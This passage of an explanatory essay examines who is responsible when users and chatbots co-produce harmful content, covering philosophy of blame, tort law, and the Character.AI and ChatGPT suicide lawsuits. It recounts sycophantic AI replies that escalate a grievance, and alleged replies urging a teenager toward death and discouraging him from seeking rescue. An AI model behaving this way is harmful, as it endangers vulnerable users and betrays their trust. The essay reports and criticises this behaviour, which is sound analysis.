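# Who is responsible when a user and an AI model produce harmful content together

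## The parties to a harmful conversation and what each can be responsible for

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to what a person writes. Some of that text does harm by encouraging violence, feeding a delusion or sexualising a real person. Often no single message explains the result. A user writes something dark, the model's reply goes a little further, the user builds on the reply, and half an hour later the conversation contains text that neither side produced at the start. This process is called escalation, and it results in co-authored output, which is content whose harmful features depend on contributions from both the user and the model.

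A harmful conversation involves three parties. The user is the person who converses with the model, whether or not they are the one harmed. The deployer is the company that offers the chatbot to users and sets its persona, age limits and monitoring. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. OpenAI is both deployer and developer of ChatGPT, but a start-up that rents a developer's model and gives it a new persona is only the deployer.

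### A story that becomes advice

In an invented case, a man who has lost his warehouse job opens a companion app, a chatbot that a start-up markets as a friend, and asks for a short story about a sacked worker who hates his old manager. The model writes a gloomy page. In his second message, the man asks for more anger and gives the fictional manager his real manager's name, and the model makes both changes. In his third, he admits that the worker is more or less himself, and the model replies that his rage makes sense and continues the story. He then asks what the worker would do if he had any courage, and the model has the worker drive to the manager's house at night to frighten him. In the fifth message, the man switches from "he" to "I" and says he is thinking of going on Friday. The model praises his resolve. In the sixth, he asks whether he should really do it, and the model replies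 that he has waited long enough.

The man supplied the grievance, the real name, the switch from "he" to "I" and the final question. The deployer's share is harder to see because it lies in the app's settings. Suppose the start-up's hidden instructions, which precede every conversation, tell the model to be a loyal friend and never to step out of the role. Suppose also that the start-up runs no check for threats against real people, and that its app has stored the fact that the man lives alone. The developer trained a model that writes good fiction and tends to go along with the user. It also trained the model to refuse a blunt request for encouragement to threaten someone, but that training failed after five turns of story. If any one of these contributions had been different, the sixth reply might well have been different too.

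### Why the sixth reply depends on the first five

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, write the calculation as

P(tokenₜ₊₁ | tokens up to t, θ)

which is the probability of the next token, given every token so far and θ, the numbers that the model acquired in training. The software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, stresses that because of the draw, the same conversation can yield different replies on different runs. So nobody at either company picked the words about waiting long enough, and another run might have produced a plea to stay at home.

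The core model keeps nothing between replies. Each time the man presses send, the app resubmits the start-up's instructions, the stored facts about him, his earlier messages and the model's earlier replies. After a third reply saying that his rage makes sense, a similar sixth reply is more likely than it would be without that history, because the earlier replies are now part of the input. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once, so in a very long conversation the oldest turns may drop out unless the deployer saves them in a database and feeds them back. Users often feel that they are talking to a stable partner who remembers them. Bertina and Shakeri, of the company Bertix AI, attribute that impression to the infrastructure and product design around the model.

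Training can also contribute by making a model sycophantic, which means it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interests. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly have people compare its replies, then adjust it to produce more of what those people preferred. If the raters prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in general terms that users put their assumptions and aims into their messages, and an accommodating model returns them in a "coherent and persuasive form". They ran no training experiment. Chat logs and experiments are needed to establish how often real conversations escalate and whether the user or the model usually drives the escalation.

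### Cause, blame, duty and liability

People who argue about chatbots use "responsible" in at least four senses and switch between them. The simplest is causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. He caused it, but if he had no reason to expect it, he may well not be to blame. Blame, the second sense, is moral criticism for past conduct. The third is duty, which is what a party must do to prevent or repair harm. A duty can exist before anything has gone wrong, as a lawyer's duties to a client do. The fourth is liability, a legal obligation to pay, which a court can impose on a party that nobody blames.

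The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. In the invented case, the start-up might not be to blame for the first such conversation but still have a duty to change the persona on Monday morning. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes three ways liability can miss the people who influenced events. No one may be liable, several parties may be liable but some avoid it, or the law may hold the wrong party liable, such as the human operator nearest to the machine. With a chatbot, the nearest human is the user, who could be wrongly held liable in the same way.

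Blame has the strictest conditions. A person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she breaks an arm. On the usual view, John is directly to blame only if he knew what the button did, was aware of what made pressing it wrong, and foresaw that harm might follow. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could do something else. Ignorance excuses him unless it is his own fault, for instance because he threw away the operating booklet unread.

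Philosophers disagree about how specific John's foresight must be. Some say he must have foreseen a broken arm, others that it is enough to have foreseen that someone would get hurt. This matters greatly for AI companies because any developer can foresee that some user with a grievance will look for encouragement, but none foresees this particular man and this particular manager. Requiring specific foresight would clear nearly every company of blame for nearly everything, while accepting general foresight would clear few.

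Philosophers also disagree about culpable ignorance. Michael Zimmerman and others hold that people are to blame for not knowing something only if they knowingly did what caused their ignorance. On this view, a company that dropped its tests of long conversations to save a week, aware of what it might miss, would be to blame, but a company where nobody thought of running them would not. Critics object that this would let anyone avoid blame simply by not thinking about right and wrong. The objection seems especially strong in the case of companies, which decide for themselves what to test and can hire people to think of what they have missed.

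The man chose every message and could have closed the app. By the fifth turn he knew he was talking about a real person. If he goes to the house, he meets both conditions more plainly than anyone else. But he never saw the start-up's instructions, and he may have taken the replies for an independent opinion when they largely repeated his own view. A child or a person in psychosis may have far less control and understanding than he has. Germani and Spitale ask users to write prompts with humility about their own assumptions, which is a fair demand on someone drafting a policy paper but a hard one for someone in a rage at two in the morning to meet.

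The start-up, as the deployer, had a good deal of control because it wrote the persona, decided what to store and could have scanned or stopped the conversation. But it could not retrain a rented model. Its knowledge depended on what it chose to look at, so the booklet John threw away matters more to the deployer than to any other party.

The developer is furthest from the conversation. *When AI Moves Downstream*, by the computing ethicists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, offers a scheme for deciding how much responsibility developers have for what others do with their software. Someone who writes a compiler, a tool that turns code into runnable programs, has little responsibility for what other people compile. Someone who writes software that matches DNA samples has a good deal, because the use is narrow and the data sensitive. The scheme gives mixed results for AI software, because its riskiness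 and training data count towards holding the developer responsible, while its general-purpose nature counts against.

Grodzinsky and colleagues also argue that a developer's lack of control over who uses its software adds to its responsibility. This seems backwards if blame requires control. It makes more sense as a point about duty, because a company that cannot choose its users has to take more care before release. They insist that developers have a duty to anticipate problems at that stage, but allow that when a developer has met this duty and harm still follows, its responsibility may be only "vicarious", closer to a parent's shame over a grown child's conduct than to guilt.

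### A gap, or too many people to ask

The case is harder if the user is twelve, the start-up tested its persona with care, and the developer had no sign of trouble. Then possibly nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who raised it some two decades ago about machines that learn. Because people programmed the machine, it does not look like a moral agent that could take the blame. But its programmers seem to escape blame too, because the machine learns so much by itself that they cannot foresee all it will do.

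For chatbots, the argument is strong when applied to a single sentence, because nobody could have predicted that exact reply. It is much weaker when applied to a pattern of behavior, because a company can test before release whether its model goes along with users over many turns. Whether there is a responsibility gap therefore depends heavily on how specific foresight has to be, which is disputed.

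*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a division of the responsibility gap into four kinds, including the culpability gap, where nobody can justly be blamed or held legally liable, and the moral accountability gap, where people cannot trace and explain what the system did. The second can remain even when someone is clearly to blame. For example, the start-up might be plainly at fault for a persona that never breaks character, and its engineers might still be unable to tell the manager's family why the model produced that reply.

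Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises Daniel Tigard's argument for this view as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible. If we can trace it neither to people nor to a machine fit for blame, it was a mistake to demand that someone take the blame. A bereaved family is unlikely to find the second answer satisfying. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the puzzle to older problems that are not specific to AI: either so many people contribute to a harm that no individual's part stands out, or a group is responsible as a group.

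In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued that AI leaves us with too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and drove on. He owes the parents an answer that explains what happened and what care he took, and shows that he takes their loss seriously. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, "strict" because it does not require fault. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

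Next he adds more people. Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the fog seems to clear; Dan fits tyres with poor grip on wet roads; the car skids and crashes. Neither contribution would have been enough alone. Kiener holds that both must answer for the whole crash, since a second contributor gives the first no excuse. Responsibility of this sort is not a pie in which each extra guest means a smaller slice. How much each contributed can affect how pressing their duty to answer is, and whom the victims should approach first, but not whether they have to answer at all. If the man's messages, the start-up's persona and the developer's training were each necessary for the sixth reply, and only together enough, then the conversation has the same structure as the crash. The man, the start-up and the developer would all owe the manager an explanation, whatever a court later decided about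 money. (Whether the man and the model also did something *together*, in the sense that two people paint a house together, is a different matter.)

Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma. Nobody can in practice call every contributor to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that suitable people volunteer to take responsibility, so that others can question them without unfairness. Companies facing lawsuits may rarely do so. Another objection is that answering for harm is not the same as being blamed for it, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harm, it is unclear what blame would add, except where the answers reveal real fault. This reply may work for blame, but it does not help with compensation, because a family that receives a full explanation may still have to pay for a funeral.

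Related views spread responsibility across everyone involved. Germani and Spitale divide it among users, developers, institutions and societies, and *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* distributes it across the layers of a system while maintaining that it stays with human beings. These views fit the facts of co-authored output well enough, but they give little practical guidance. They imply that the start-up and the developer both have something to repair, but don't specify who must go first or how much each must do.

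### Whether the model itself can bear a share

Most authors assign the model no responsibility. Keshet argues that only an agent that can commit itself to something can be responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to treat an action as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only the people who read it give the number that meaning, and a thermometer that shows the wrong number is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet puts language models in the same class, so in Keshet's view the model could not commit itself to the advice to stop waiting or later disown it.

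Keshet considers several objections. One is that we often predict a model's behaviour best by treating it *as if* it had beliefs. Keshet answers that a useful prediction does not show that those beliefs mean anything to the system. Another is that models discuss ethics fluently, but a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in the next, without being committed to either position. Keshet's weakest reply is to functionalists, who hold that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. Keshet answers that the right role does not make the state meaningful for the system, but this is the point functionalists dispute. Keshet's account of training is also partly out of date. It describes models that learn only by predicting existing text, while developers now also train them on scores for their own output.

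*Find the Gap* makes an argument that relies less on a theory of mind. It argues that blame works on beings who can feel shame or fear losing someone's respect, and that software can do neither.

People who count the model among the responsible parties do not have to claim that it feels anything. Hyungrae Noh of Pusan National University, whose study is reported in BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, accepts that AI systems form no intentions and do not grasp the moral meaning of what they do. He follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in arguing that responsibility does not require those capacities, so developers, users and AI systems share a duty to deal with harm even when nobody intended or foresaw it. The practical appeal is that people can start correcting errors without first finding someone to blame. Christian List compares some AI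 systems to organisations, and we hold companies responsible even though they have no inner life of their own.

List's comparison seriously challenges Keshet because it suggests that the demand for inner meaning may be too strict. But a company, unlike the model in the companion app, has money and has directors who can explain themselves and change its policy. When the model needs correcting, the developer retrains it or the deployer rewrites its instructions, so in practice any duty assigned to the model falls to them. Nobody pays the model's share of the damages unless the law makes someone else liable for it.

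### The legal terms

Lawyers classify such cases using terms from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. California's versions are a good place to start because OpenAI and several other developers are headquartered there and the state's Judicial Council publishes model jury instructions.

**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024) has jurors weigh what a company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. For a loyal-friend persona, they would weigh how likely it was to encourage a user with a real target, and how bad the harm could be, against the burden of adding a check.

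Under **strict liability**, a company that sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. Under Kiener's answerability, by contrast, a driver who proves that he took care escapes blame. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that jurors must look at the product and not at the manufacturer's conduct. The doctrine developed around tangible goods, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes, so a claimant must first persuade a court that a chatbot is a product.

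A **design defect** is a flaw in how a product was designed. Many definitions add that the flaw must make the product unreasonably dangerous, but claimants in California do not have to prove that. Under *Barker*, they can show a defect in either of two ways. Under the consumer-expectation test, in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the product must have been less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect "when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". The judge first decides whether ordinary people can form such expectations about the product. They probably expect a companion app not to urge them to go to a stranger's home, but it is unclear what they expect of a model after two hundred turns. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove to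 the jury that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. If the design included a persona that never breaks character, for example, the company would have to show that the better fiction was worth the risk.

**Failure to warn** covers dangers that the seller knew of, or that accepted science could have revealed, and that ordinary consumers would not have recognised. The missing warning must also have been a substantial factor in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) cites a ruling that limits the duty of companies that supply parts for other people's products, which matters to developers who rent out their models. Courts ask whether the part was dangerous in itself, whether the buyer altered it significantly, whether the supplier helped design the finished product, and whether the buyer could have found the hazard. A developer that helped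 tune the persona would be in a worse position than one that only sold access.

**Comparative fault** reduces compensation by the claimant's own share of responsibility. The company must prove that the claimant was negligent and that the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), the jury sets the claimant's share as a percentage and the judge reduces the compensation accordingly. The **misuse defence** can defeat a strict-liability claim altogether, but only if the misuse was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. This is hard to prove when a model's own replies are part of what happened. In a case against the gunmaker Glock, a California court held that the claimant's possibly criminal storage of his pistol did not by itself rule out a design-defect claim.

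If the man drives to the house on Friday and hurts his old manager, the manager has no fault of his own that would reduce his damages. The man's fault still counts, as that of a third person, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*. Courts may use the same instruction to divide liability between a careless defendant and a strictly liable one, which could be the position of the start-up and the developer.

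## Sewell Setzer and Character.AI: the maker of the app and the maker of the model

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the start-up behind the app, along with its two founders and Google. Her case was one of the first American lawsuits to apply product liability to a chatbot. The defendants asked the court to dismiss it before anyone heard evidence. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused most of that request in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The facts in the order are therefore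 Garcia's allegations, and no trial ever tested them.

Sewell talked to several characters, including a teacher and a supposedly licensed therapist, but mostly to ones imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially the queen Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote under names such as Daenero and Jaeden Targaryen. The app lets users set up these "personas", which affect how characters reply. The role-play became romantic and in places sexual. In one exchange he told Daenerys that his world was cruel and that he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living so they could be together again. The character asked him to stay faithful and to ignore the romantic interest of other women.

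Garcia alleged that Setzer was addicted within a couple of months. He left his school basketball team, spent more time alone in his room, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist who knew nothing about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected social media. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later, on the day he died, he found it and promised Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he came right now, and the character urged him to.

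Without the earlier conversations, the model's last reply reads like a line from a love story. Sewell introduced the word "home", whatever he meant by it, and the model invited him to come. Garcia also alleged that characters had made remarks about suicide in earlier conversations, so the chat history may have supported a darker reading. A trial could have established whether any of that history was still part of the model's input on the last night.

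### Who shaped the characters

At least three parties helped produce what Sewell read, and Garcia alleged that a fourth did too. Sewell chose the characters, picked his personas and wrote his side of every conversation. Other users may have contributed, because anyone can create a custom character by entering a name, description and definition, and then share it.

Character Technologies supplied both the model and its characters' humanlike manner. The characters typed "Uhm" and "Heh", and often insisted they were real people when asked. The app also displayed the dots that normally mean a person is typing. It was rated suitable for ages twelve and up until August 2024. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described such mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, and a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of the child as deliberate ways to hook children.

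Garcia alleged that work on the model underlying Character.AI had begun inside Google. She made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a claimant thinks is true but cannot yet prove. The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, it rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model.

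According to Garcia, custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, whatever description a user types in. If she is right, the company can hardly present itself as a host for other people's creations, as a social network might. Her claim is plausible, because a few lines about a dragon queen cannot teach a model to write dialogue. But even a short text can have a large effect. In the invented companion app, a brief instruction never to leave the role helped turn a story into advice. Judge Conway treated the degree of users' influence as uncertain, both for custom characters and for personas. Engineers could measure it by replaying the same messages many times with and without the description and comparing the replies.

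### Design and content

Garcia's strict-liability claims required a product, and courts have mostly refused to treat ideas as products. One court rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a stabbing, and another declined to treat the words and pictures of *Dungeons & Dragons* as a product. Courts disagree about online platforms. A California state court considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed product-liability claims over particular social media features.

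Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about the design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and had no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Her complaints about content concerned the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide.

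The judge relied on two earlier cases. In the first, a Lyft driver hit someone who then claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court let the product claim proceed because the alleged fault lay in the app, regardless of the ideas it conveyed. In the second, the claimant sought to hold the dating app Grindr liable for its decisions to omit age detection and to show the nearest users first, not for what users wrote to each other. Neither case is a strong precedent, because the first was decided by a trial court and the second produced only a recommendation that no judge had adopted when the parties ended the case.

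Age checks are easy to classify as design because they work the same way whatever the Daenerys chatbot writes, and jurors could assess them without reading any chats. In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This change does not prove that the earlier design was defective, but it makes it harder to argue that separating children from adults was not feasible.

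The romantic replies are harder to classify as content or design. When the chatbot, playing a queen, tells her lover to ignore other women, the line looks like content because such characters are common in fiction. But no person wrote it for Sewell. A model produced it, based on how the company had trained it, what the company had left unfiltered, and everything Sewell had typed. To call this a design defect, Garcia would have to argue that the system directed romance at a 14-year-old, and she could prove that only by showing the jury the romantic messages.

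In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, calls the ruling's line between the app's defects and its ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He adds that designing an app is a form of expression. He also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. But a month after the order, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. That decision did not concern companion apps, but it means the First Amendment does not bar every online age-check requirement.

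His main objection is stronger. The best reply, which comes from the Lyft and Grindr cases, is that a claimant may need the content as evidence without claiming that the content itself was wrongful. One way to apply this to a chatbot is to imagine the same words sent to a different reader. The jealous line would be harmless if an adult had asked for a romance, so the complaint must be about the design of a system that sends it to a child.

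Encouragement to die is dangerous for almost any reader, so the words themselves seem to be the problem, and the judge's rule would then make product law weakest against the worst replies. A claimant can avoid this result by pointing to a missing safeguard, such as a check that interrupts the role-play when a user talks about dying. Goldman can answer that a claimant could blame almost any sentence on a missing filter. Judge Conway's reasoning is open to this objection. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but one could equally argue that a dangerous book does harm only because somebody printed it.

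The distinction is still usable if claimants must name a general change to the system that the company could have made beforehand and that would have prevented similar harm in many conversations. Age checks and a limit on romantic role-play with minors would qualify, but a demand that the company should have blocked one ambiguous sentence about coming home would not.

Negligence claims avoid part of the problem because they do not require a product, but they do require a duty. A duty to prevent someone's suicide usually depends on having custody of the person, as a hospital does, and neither company had custody of Sewell. The judge instead found a duty because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. Under Florida law, a general risk to others is enough to create this duty, so Garcia did not have to show that anyone foresaw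 Sewell's death in particular.

The failure-to-warn claim also survived, based on Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers. Goldman asks whether she ever used the service, since a parent who never opens an app will not see a warning inside it. The judge dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, reasoning that the alleged conduct was not legally outrageous enough and that, in any case, the defendants had not directed it at Garcia.

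### Whether the replies were speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because Character.AI's users have a right to receive its output. Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law stopped it from serving. But the defendants still had to show that the output was speech. They compared the characters to figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. She replied that they had not explained how a chatbot resembles these things in the respects that matter, or "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

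Judge Conway reasoned that speech has to express something. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media. Barrett had wondered whether a platform's owners make any expressive choice when they use a language model to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which posts qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example, and said she was not prepared to hold that it was speech "at this stage", which left the question open.

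*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". Goldman argues more bluntly that words strung together are speech by definition, and that she should have asked who was speaking. He also sees why the defendants might have preferred to avoid that question. Because they relied on their users' right to listen, they never had to say who wrote the replies, and could still deny being publishers if somebody sued them for defamation.

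Goldman seems right that the output is speech in the ordinary sense, since a reader can learn from it or enjoy it whether or not a human chose the words. But a company that wants protection as a speaker has to accept the replies as its own expression, which makes it harder to blame them on the user or on chance. The listener's argument has a different weakness, because the listener here was a boy who was allegedly addicted to what he received and used it to harm himself. Goldman admits that this makes him "extremely uncomfortable."

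### When a supplier answers for the app

Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component. Florida, much like California, holds a component maker liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped integrate the component into the finished product and the integration created a defect that caused the harm.

Judge Conway reasoned that if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had supplied no component. For comparison, she cited a case in which the court refused to treat a brand-name drug company as a supplier to generic drug makers that had copied its label. But Garcia claimed that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that without Google's processors Character.AI would not have been a product. The judge held that this, if true, was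 enough to count as substantial participation. A car-seat maker in an earlier case had done less, since it had worked with the carmaker on the seats but had not substantially taken part in building them into the car.

The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words. Google's own employees had warned of this problem with LaMDA, saying that people tend to assume somebody is behind a text and accountable for it. Their warnings also helped Garcia's separate claim that Google had aided a wrong, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. The judge let that claim proceed too, noting that Google had tailored its services to the start-up, whereas Twitter, in a Supreme Court case about terrorist content, had offered the same service to everyone. Goldman objects that a concern from 2021 does not show what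 Google knew later, because either company might have dealt with the problem in the meantime.

The hardware argument is the weakest part of the ruling. A homework app needs processors as much as a companion app does, and supplying them gives a company no say over age ratings or romantic role-play. Google's alleged contribution to the model is a better reason to keep the company in the case, especially when combined with the employees' warnings.

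Goldman fears that any developer who lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for whatever they make. Developers might then offer only their own apps, and a market that already favours a few large companies would become more concentrated. Garcia's claim about integration does not support such a broad rule, because it depends on what Google allegedly did for this particular app. But the rule on defective components could reach a supplier that only sold access to its model, so liability for a general-purpose model would depend on what counts as a defect.

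The case for holding a model's supplier responsible is much stronger when the model encourages a user who talks about dying than when it has a humanlike manner. Such encouragement is dangerous in nearly every app, and a developer can test for it before release, whereas a language tutor or a novelist's assistant needs a humanlike manner. This suggests that the supplier should answer for behaviour that would be dangerous in most apps built on its model, while the deployer answers for what it adds, such as a persona or a lax age limit. A supplier that helps tune the app should share responsibility for those additions.

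Character.AI's later history is a harder case. To save money, the company stopped developing its own models and further trained open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, according to court papers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a companion app uses it and cannot withdraw it, so a claimant would struggle to show that the developer helped with integration. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters supplies the component itself, which is more than sharing a technique. If the deployer's extra training had removed the model's safeguards, the developer would have a good defence. The defence would be much weaker if the model already behaved dangerously when the deployer downloaded it.

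### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

No court will answer these questions in Garcia's case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and KEYT reported that the terms were not immediately available. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Finalising the deal took until October, according to Jones (*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). The settlement did not establish who was at fault, whether the app was defective or whether its replies caused Sewell's death. A trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case also does not bind other courts.

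On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company partly blamed its legal costs, but Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to its filings, the business was unsustainable even without them. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million, according to figures Bot Mutiny takes from Koebler's reporting. The bankruptcy is weak evidence for Goldman's earlier warning that lawsuits might extinguish the AI industry, since the company was losing money on its ordinary operations.

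Character.AI held an auction on 1 December and chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to take over the app, the brand and the AI models. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives the price as over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both deals need the approval of the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

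The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the court agrees, the buyer gets the app without the old debts, except for any it chooses to take on. Injured users and their families must then seek payment from the sale proceeds. A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The two bids bring in at most about $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's reported debts, so a family with a valid claim may recover only part of it, or nothing. This gives the ruling on Google a practical importance it lacked in 2025, because a claimant who can also sue a solvent supplier has another possible source of payment. State law determines how much of the shortfall that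 supplier must cover.

A company in Chapter 11 that keeps its chatbot running still owes its users a duty of care. A sale can free the buyer from liability for Sewell's death, but a buyer that runs the app becomes the deployer, owes a duty to its users, including children, and is responsible for what happens from then on. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The company says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety standards. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed before the auction had existed for one day when the company picked it, so there was no record by which to judge such a commitment.

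The attorneys general also objected to the sale of users' chats, including those of 2.1 million minors. Jones recounts from the states' filing that, in a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. The company now says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or their data. But the sale includes the models, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model. Jones points to a 2022 order in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, made a weight-loss company destroy models built on children's data, and asks whether Sewell's chats helped to train the models now for sale. The chats that are not transferred are also evidence, and if what remains of the company deletes them before it closes, families who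 have not yet sued will lose the record of what their child wrote and what the model replied.

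## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: when the user breaks the rules

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT for about seven months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI both built the model, GPT-4o, and ran the app, so there is no separate supplier who might share responsibility. Much of the dispute is about Adam's own conduct. In its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued, among other things, that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. Garcia's case settled before a jury could consider the user's conduct. Both the Raines' account and OpenAI's are claims made in a lawsuit, not findings.

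### What the Raines allege

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, describes how Adam's use of ChatGPT gradually changed. He began using it in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his dog and his grandmother died. In December he told the model that knowing suicide was possible calmed him when he was anxious, and it replied that many anxious people find comfort in that thought. From January it allegedly answered his questions about methods, sometimes adding details of crisis services, and his questions became more specific. In March he told it about several attempts.

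One exchange from that month matters most for judging Adam's share of responsibility. He had tried to let his mother see an injury, and she had not reacted. A few days later, the model told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her. He then wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so somebody would find it and try to stop him. The model asked him not to, and proposed that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. If the quotation is accurate and fair to its context, Adam was suggesting a way to be rescued and the model discouraged it. He had not evaded any safeguard to get that reply, so it is hard to see how a defence based on rule-breaking could cover it.

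The Raines blame three things that OpenAI did. The first is the design of GPT-4o, which stored personal details by default, wrote as if it had feelings, flattered users and kept asking follow-up questions. They allege that OpenAI chose these features to make people dependent. The company has admitted that GPT-4o's replies at one point became "overly supportive but disingenuous", which supports the claim about flattery. The alleged motive is harder to prove, because memory and a friendly manner also make a chatbot a better homework tutor.

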